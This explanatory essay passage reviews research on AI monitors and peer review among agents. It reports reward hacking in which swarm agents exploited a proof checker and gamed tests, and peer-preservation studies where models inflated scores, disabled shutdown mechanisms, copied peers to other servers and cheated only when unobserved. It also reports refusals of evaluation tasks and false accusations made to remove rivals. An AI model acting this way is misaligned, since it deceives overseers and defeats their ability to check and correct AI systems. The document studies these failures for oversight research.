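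Researchers found a similar effect with simpler questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. The effect did not occur when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. The label did make a difference here, perhaps because the model would otherwise have treated the answer as its own, whereas Khullar and colleagues labeled actions that were already in a user turn.

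The cause may be a habit from training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct it when someone else presents it. This blind spot averaged 64.5% on the benchmark's measure and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Starting the model's next sentence with a word such as "But" or "However" prompted some corrections, so the models could recognise those errors. Models that had seen few corrections in training rarely corrected themselves unprompted. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would explain these results, even if the models have no bias in their own favour.

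### Tests on stored actions overrate monitors

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed sample of actions that other models or people produced. This is convenient because every monitor judges the same cases, but it misses most of the bias that the monitor will show when it judges output it has just produced.

In the code-correctness task, Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 in both conversational formats when the judge had not written the patches. A developer who relied on that figure would expect almost perfect judgement and choose a threshold that let through far more broken patches in real use. Part of the gap could be a difference between the two judges, because Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches in the fixed-sample condition, while GPT-5 judged its own in the other. But the same pattern appeared across most pairings of author and judge.

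The problem also affects methods that ask a model to confess to misconduct in a follow-up question, since these use the previous-turn format. A commenter on the *Self-Attribution Bias* post on the forum LessWrong, who works on such confessions, concluded that models do go easier on themselves when asked this way. The commenter was also puzzled that almost all the monitors seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, even in a fresh context. That is odd if monitors separate good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, so the 0.99 may not hold for every model that writes or judges patches.

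These findings concern self-monitoring. An in-band monitor is often a separate agent that reads the other agents' messages as someone else's words, which Khullar and colleagues did not test. Their results for patches by other models suggest that a different model in the same conversation would be less prone to this kind of leniency. But their tasks were short, usually one action followed by one rating. A monitor that has cooperated with an agent for many turns, or shares its goal, could become lenient for other reasons.

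### Self-preference among unlabelled answers

A model may also favour its own work when nothing in the conversation presents that work as its own. Researchers call this self-preference and usually measure it by having models rank or score anonymous answers by different authors. A fresh context should remove self-attribution bias, but the model may still prefer its own wording and ideas.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the gap by about 0.09 places, which is more evidence that labels are not the cause.

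Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for its quality but not for the judges' medical opinions. A model that considers one treatment best will recommend it and rank that recommendation highly. Without an answer key, nobody can tell how often such a judge was wrong.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. A judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed a criterion if it had written the answer itself. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing answers as those of other models. But its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so it made few mistakes about other models' code, and dividing by such a low error rate can easily produce a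 very large ratio.

Such ratios are also hard to interpret because the tests that a strong model fails tend to be hard, and a model that could not solve a problem may be unable to recognise anyone's wrong solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only 51% of the examples they re-examined from earlier research remained statistically significant. On a reading test, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but favoured other models' wrong answers even more often.

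Pombal and colleagues say the bias they found persists when they control for difficulty. Most models Roytburg and colleagues tested were older and smaller. So self-preference is probably real, but many published figures exaggerate it. This objection does not affect Khullar and colleagues' main result, because they compared one model's ratings of the same patch.

### Mistakes that similar models share

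A monitor can also pass another model's mistake because it would have made the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. They built it on a simpler formula:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how confident they are.

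Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers by 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that shares a model's misconception would mark the resulting wrong answer as correct, so this pattern can arise without any preference for a related model's style.

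Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion, and found that even models from different developers can make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

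*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Unlikely outcomes account for part of any such correlation, because they make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But they should affect human forecasters too, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

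Majority voting does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A vote that includes weak models might do worse than the best model even without shared errors. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of questions.

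### Starting a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues consider self-attribution bias relatively easy to avoid. A developer can copy the transcript and the action into a new context, where the monitor reads them as material to assess rather than as its own earlier turns. The researchers found little sign that monitors favoured their own patches when the patches were in a user turn.

A fresh monitor takes more computing time because it has to process the transcript from the beginning, while a monitor that continues the agent's conversation can reuse stored calculations for all the text the model has already processed. Giving the fresh monitor only the action would reduce the computation but could lose evidence. If it receives the whole transcript, it also receives the agent's excuses, so a fresh context alone doesn't prevent persuasion or misleading descriptions. The reviewers of the Hugging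 Face attack worked in separate contexts and still adopted the attackers' point of view.

Evidence that fresh contexts help reviewers find ordinary mistakes is weak. Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed that a model review its work in a new session and reported that it found errors better that way. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), excluded one run because its records might not have been genuine model output. The advantage then shrank to 28.6% against 27.1% on a score that combines the share of planted errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. That difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewer in the fresh session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

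These results may not conflict with Khullar and colleagues' findings, because Song asked reviewers to find planted errors, not to decide whether to approve an action. A model might find the same flaws in both settings but excuse more of them in its own conversation.

An engineer at Anthropic found that a separate evaluator can make such excuses too. The company's agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, so the engineer gave the assessment to a separate agent. In early runs, that agent found real problems, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. Its judgements became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. Even so, the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. The full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, though it also included a planning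 agent and built a much more ambitious program.

### Using a different model

Using a different model as the checker is a more promising remedy for shared mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They measured how much a checker helps by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the accuracy of the answers the checker accepts. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

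Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checkers in other model families. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. The checkers saw only the problem and the answer, so this bias remained even without the earlier conversation. Some newer models may also have gained little from checking their own answers because they had already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 models showed signs of such checking in 96% of their answers.

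Song's experiment gives some support for mixing models. It used 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, compared with 64 for two fresh reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using different models. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed the other 65 errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would both have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3, which is substantial for models from rival companies.

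A weaker outside reviewer can do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewers could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

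Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but it raised the cost per problem from $0.19 to $0.44 and the time from 39 to 112 seconds. Claude working alone solved slightly more problems, at $0.23 per problem. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke more of them than it repaired, so Claude would have done better without a reviewer.

A monitor that only flags actions can't break working code, but a weak one could do similar damage by raising false alarms, or could miss problems that a stronger model would detect. When an agent already runs on the strongest model available, developers must choose between monitoring it with the same model and using a different one that will probably be less capable.

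## AI agents judging their peers

Agents that work together also judge one another, either because a developer has told them to or because they notice something wrong. Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how well they do it. In one, models that had to evaluate other models inflated those models' scores to save them from being shut down. In the other, about a quarter of a large group of agents investigated or protested against their peers' cheating without being asked.

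### Scoring a model that faces shutdown

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models routine tasks at a fictional company. They designed every task so that doing it honestly would get another model, the peer, shut down (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown. The researchers call the resistance they observed "peer-preservation".

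*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on the forum LessWrong, describes the two scoring tasks. In one, a model marked 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The company would retire the peer if its score fell below a threshold, and the answers were bad enough to fail. In the other, the model graded a year of financial data from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the honest grade was a C, which triggered the peer's shutdown. The researchers measured inflation as the difference from a baseline, presumably to allow for ordinary marking mistakes.

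The researchers also told the model about its past work with the peer, summarised as a trust score out of 10. A cooperative peer had 9.5, a mixed one 5.2 and an uncooperative one 2.1. This history did not affect whether the 20 answers were right, so an independent judge would have given the same marks in all three conditions.

All seven models protected the peer to some degree, even after a hostile history with it, and more so after a friendly one. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons to mark wrong answers right, and noted that this would lift the peer above the threshold. In some runs, models inflated scores only when they thought nobody was watching, so a developer who announced a check might see only accurate marks. Some models also resisted in other ways, such as disabling the shutdown mechanism. The highest rates Kahn reports (up to 99.7%) are for those acts, not for inflated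 scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. A monitor that refuses isn't doing its job, but it does less damage than one that reports a false score, because people know the assessment is missing.

The replication covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and also got results that differed from its first ones, perhaps because Google had changed the model since. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

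### Whether the scenarios were too artificial

Some critics suspect that the set-up produced the result. According to the blog post *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, Axios reported their concern that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. If so, a model might have protected its peer because a loyal colleague in a story would. The researchers also list role-play as a possible cause, along with patterns in the training data and an overgeneralised idea of harm.

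Potter replied that the team had never claimed the models had a genuine motive. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the group behind the study, likewise calls peer-preservation a purely descriptive label. Song argued that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause.

Song is right that a false score misleads people whether or not the model was playing a role, but the cause matters for predicting when models will give false scores. If they do so because of dramatic details such as an imminent shutdown, a monitor that isn't told the consequences of its scores may not inflate them. Developers could then avoid much of the problem by leaving those consequences, and any history with the peer, out of the monitor's context.

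Another objection comes from research on models that resist their own shutdown. In March 2026 Google DeepMind reported that this behaviour almost vanished when prompts didn't stress how important the model's goal was. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran one of the other scenarios, in which a model could copy the peer to another server, in two software tools that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the peer in those tests too. The software in these tests was more realistic, but the scenario was just as artificial.

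Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers as suggesting either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and found no significant difference in how strongly four models protected the two. An aversion to harm explains this better than loyalty among AI systems does. The models may have raised scores to spare whoever they were evaluating from the consequences of failing.

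If that is right, using another company's model as the monitor may not help, since the leniency would not depend on the models being related. More reasoning does not reliably help either. In the replication's tests of whether models would copy a peer to safety, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective.

### Cheating in a swarm of mathematical agents

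In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and used a program to check the agents' proofs. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and study a shared library of every accepted proof. Under their instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any agent that tried to bypass the checks would get no credit.

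The agents solved 37 of the problems honestly in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the checking program. Its fake proofs went into the library like any others, and agents looking there for good techniques copied the method. Less than half an hour later, the swarm had fake proofs for the other 34 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

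Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Nine cheated outright, five cheated after refusing, 24 audited the proofs or protested, and 62 never noticed. The problems ran out before those 62 had to choose whether to cheat, so they are not evidence of honesty. Of the 38 that did notice, 14 (37%) cheated.

These figures also don't come from 100 independent trials. The agents read one another's messages, so one persuasive warning or one early cheat could have changed what many of them did.

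### The agents that cheated after refusing

Five of the 29 agents that at first refused to cheat later gave in, the study's clearest sign that peers can persuade an agent that knows the rule and intends to follow it.

One agent saw that others had cheated without penalty and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Other agents cheated in response to competition. The system credited each problem to whoever first submitted an accepted proof and then closed the problem, so an honest agent could work for a long time and lose the problem to a fake proof. Some agents began to cheat after this happened to them repeatedly.

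These reasons concern the consequences of cheating and the disadvantages the agents already faced from being honest. None of them is an argument that fake proofs were acceptable mathematics. In this, the five agents resemble Gujarat's auditors, who could file false reports without sharing the plants' outlook. But the agents' stated reasons may be incomplete, and five agents are too few to show which reason mattered most.

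Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such influences separately in 17 experiments, mostly with the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, along with instructions not to get round the test and to report any task they could not complete. Many also saw a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat that an automated check had labelled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

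Vaid then changed one detail at a time. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But a chat message in which the cheating teammate recommended its approach had almost no effect, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it. The system's apparent approval therefore influenced agents much more than the cheating teammate's recommendation, which fits the reasons the converts in the swarm gave.

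Approval can't fully explain the copying, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An agent whose correct code keeps failing may copy the only code that shows a way to pass. The swarm's library may have encouraged copying in both ways, since it showed the method and presented it as accepted.

Models differ greatly in how readily they copy a peer's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models code from a teammate whose training had led it to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the swarm's model, cheated in 69–77% of its own submissions after seeing one kind of cheat and in 15–28% after seeing another. GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1%. A swarm using a different model might have behaved much better.

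Earlier exposure to cheating also made agents more likely to cheat. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Among agents that had seen no cheat, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a fresh context therefore seems to remove most of this influence, as it does with a model's bias towards its own actions.

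### How the shared channels exposed the cheating

Honest agents found the fake proofs through the same library that had spread them. One agent examined the accepted proofs, realised they contained no real mathematics, and wrote to tell three peers. Another confirmed the flaw with its own test but declined to exploit the flaw. It then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and withdrew from the project. Others announced a boycott, or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

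These agents could inspect the proofs, so none of them had to rely on what the cheaters said about themselves. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, the AI reviewers spent much of their time reading attackers' explanations of their own actions. A shared channel may help a monitor more when it contains the work itself than when it contains mostly explanations of the work.

The Next Web concludes from the study that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. The first claim is too strong. One agent would still have found the flaw, but the others copied the exploit from the library and would otherwise have had to discover the flaw independently. However, without the library, that first agent might have taken many of the remaining problems without anyone else seeing how.

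Clark argues that developers should give agents communication tools and monitor them. Agents without official channels may build their own, as they did with the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, and people can read an official channel more easily. But 62 agents had access to the same library and noticed nothing, so somebody has to be assigned to look at the evidence even when it is visible.

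One of Vaid's experiments suggests that making an agent a reviewer changes how it judges. GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewing teammates' code, approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet when other agents running on the same model saw those cheats in the record, nearly all labelled "rejected", 59 of 172 went on to cheat. The model could recognise a cheat, but only the workers had a faulty test to pass. This is a good reason not to give a monitor the team's task, even if it reads everything the team writes.

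Hu and colleagues also found that code review reduced the number of cheats that reached the final product. But their separate reviewing agents sometimes rejected honest solutions too, so part of the reduction may have come from the reviewers being stricter with all solutions.

### Why the protests failed

The protesting agents could not dispute an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. They sent complaints to a feedback channel that they understood to reach the organisers, but nobody monitored it during the run. The researchers read the complaints afterwards.

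Even a person who checked the channel hourly would probably have been too late, because the cheating used up the remaining problems in under half an hour. An effective complaints process in a fast system would have to pause something automatically, such as new entries to the library, until someone could look into the complaint.

Another reason, according to Vaid, is that the warnings came after the system had accepted the cheats. In one experiment, an honest teammate posted a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted". Agents evidently gave a peer's claim much less weight when it contradicted the official result.

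Early warnings can greatly reduce cheating. When a team's record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after two warnings. The swarm had 24 agents willing to object, so it might have contained the problem if the library had held new proofs back for even a few minutes. This is a guess based on programming tasks, and competition for credit in the swarm would have made restraint harder. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

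Where a warning appears also seems to matter. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it). The chat warnings worked better, perhaps because agents were more likely to read them as advice to themselves. The note and the chat warnings also differed in content, so position may not be the only reason.

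### Giving agents the power to sanction

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents a power that the swarm's protesters lacked. They simulated three settings in which agents competed: marketing products on social media, answering chatbot users, and fishing in a shared lake. Each setting had written rules, and any agent could report another for breaking them. An agent that the system removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

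Half of the agents were "good" and half "bad". The researchers trained some of the bad agents on harmful material unrelated to the simulations, such as bad medical advice. They instructed the others to win at all costs, and in some versions also encouraged them to misuse the reports.

In the simplest version, every report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the trained bad agents filed false reports to get rid of rivals, although neither their training nor their instructions had suggested it. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. A competitor that overfishes leaves less for everyone, so an accurate report served the reporter's own interest. The bad agents were therefore not impartial in any setting, even when their reports were true.

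The good agents showed no sign of deliberately misusing reports. Only bad agents reasoned explicitly about using them to eliminate competitors. In pilot runs of the chatbot setting, however, the good agents concentrated on writing good answers and overlooked obvious violations, so Ye and Steinhardt had to add a reminder to consider whether the opponent had broken a rule. An in-band monitor with its own task could miss violations in the same way without favouring anyone.

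Ye and Steinhardt then tried several ways to make reporting harder to abuse. A small language model could check each report before anyone was removed, and a stricter version also removed any agent whose report failed the check. Two others gave each agent a reputation based on its past reports. In the simpler one, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

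so a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the small model checks the target only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough.

An agent could game this formula by mixing honest reports with false ones. The last version therefore penalizes each false report more heavily than the one before, by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). Suppose an agent has filed four valid and four false reports. Under the simpler formula, its reputation is 6/11, or about 0.55, and two more of its reports against the same target would trigger a check. With escalating penalties and k = 3, its reputation is 6/37, or about 0.16, and it would take five more reports to trigger a check.

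The table shows how well each version separated rule-breaking agents from the others when the rule-breakers were the trained ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target removed at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
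| As above, and a failed report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing agents for a failed report did worse than chance in the chatbot setting, because it removed good agents for honest mistakes. Punishing every wrong accusation so harshly could also discourage agents from reporting at all. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, so they seem the safest choice when a developer doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

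Another AI judge decided which agents in the experiments had actually broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some of the reports that counted as false were probably correct. The simulated agents also had no friendly history with one another, so the results show how enforcement fails when agents want rivals removed, but not whether an agent would report a trusted partner, the situation in which the police code of silence is strongest.

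AI agents given the power to punish their peers may use it badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) simulated a game in which four players contribute tokens to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens among people but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the AI agents, and the agents that contributed more received more punishment.

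### What could explain the contrast

Model choice alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the Berkeley and DeepMind results. Gemini 3.1 Pro often rescued a peer in the Berkeley team's tests with real agent software, and all 24 of the swarm's auditors and protesters ran on the same model. The situations also differed in several ways, which probably matters more.

In the Berkeley study, a low score meant the peer would be shut down, whereas the agents that protested in the swarm asked for cheats to lose credit or be disqualified. If models are reluctant to cause serious harm, as the replication with human employees suggests, they should be more willing to report a peer when the penalty is mild. Designers would then face a tradeoff in setting penalties, since a harsher one might deter misconduct but also make a monitor less willing to report it.

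Honest agents in the swarm also had something to gain from exposing the cheats, who were taking problems from them, whereas the Berkeley evaluators gained nothing by marking accurately. But competition is a poor remedy for leniency, because it also helped turn the five converts and, in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, encouraged bad agents to make false accusations.

The swarm's instructions explicitly forbade cheating, so agents that protested had a rule to cite. The Berkeley scoring tasks had guidelines and a threshold, but the models may not have treated generous marking as an equally clear violation. A visible rule can't be enough by itself, though, because all of Vaid's agents had one and most still broke it after seeing a cheat accepted.

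The number of observers may matter most. In the Berkeley scoring tasks, one model decided the result, so its leniency was enough to produce a false score. In the swarm, anyone could inspect the library, so a single honest agent could raise an alarm. Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 14 (37%) joined in. If three agents noticed and each was equally likely to join in, the chance that all three would is about 5%. This assumes that their choices are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model that read the same messages.

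An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having one model grade the same failing work in every condition. Researchers would tell the model in some conditions that a low mark takes a point from the peer, and in others that it leads to the peer's shutdown. They could also vary whether the model competes with the peer, whether its instructions forbid inflated marks, and whether other agents can see its verdict.
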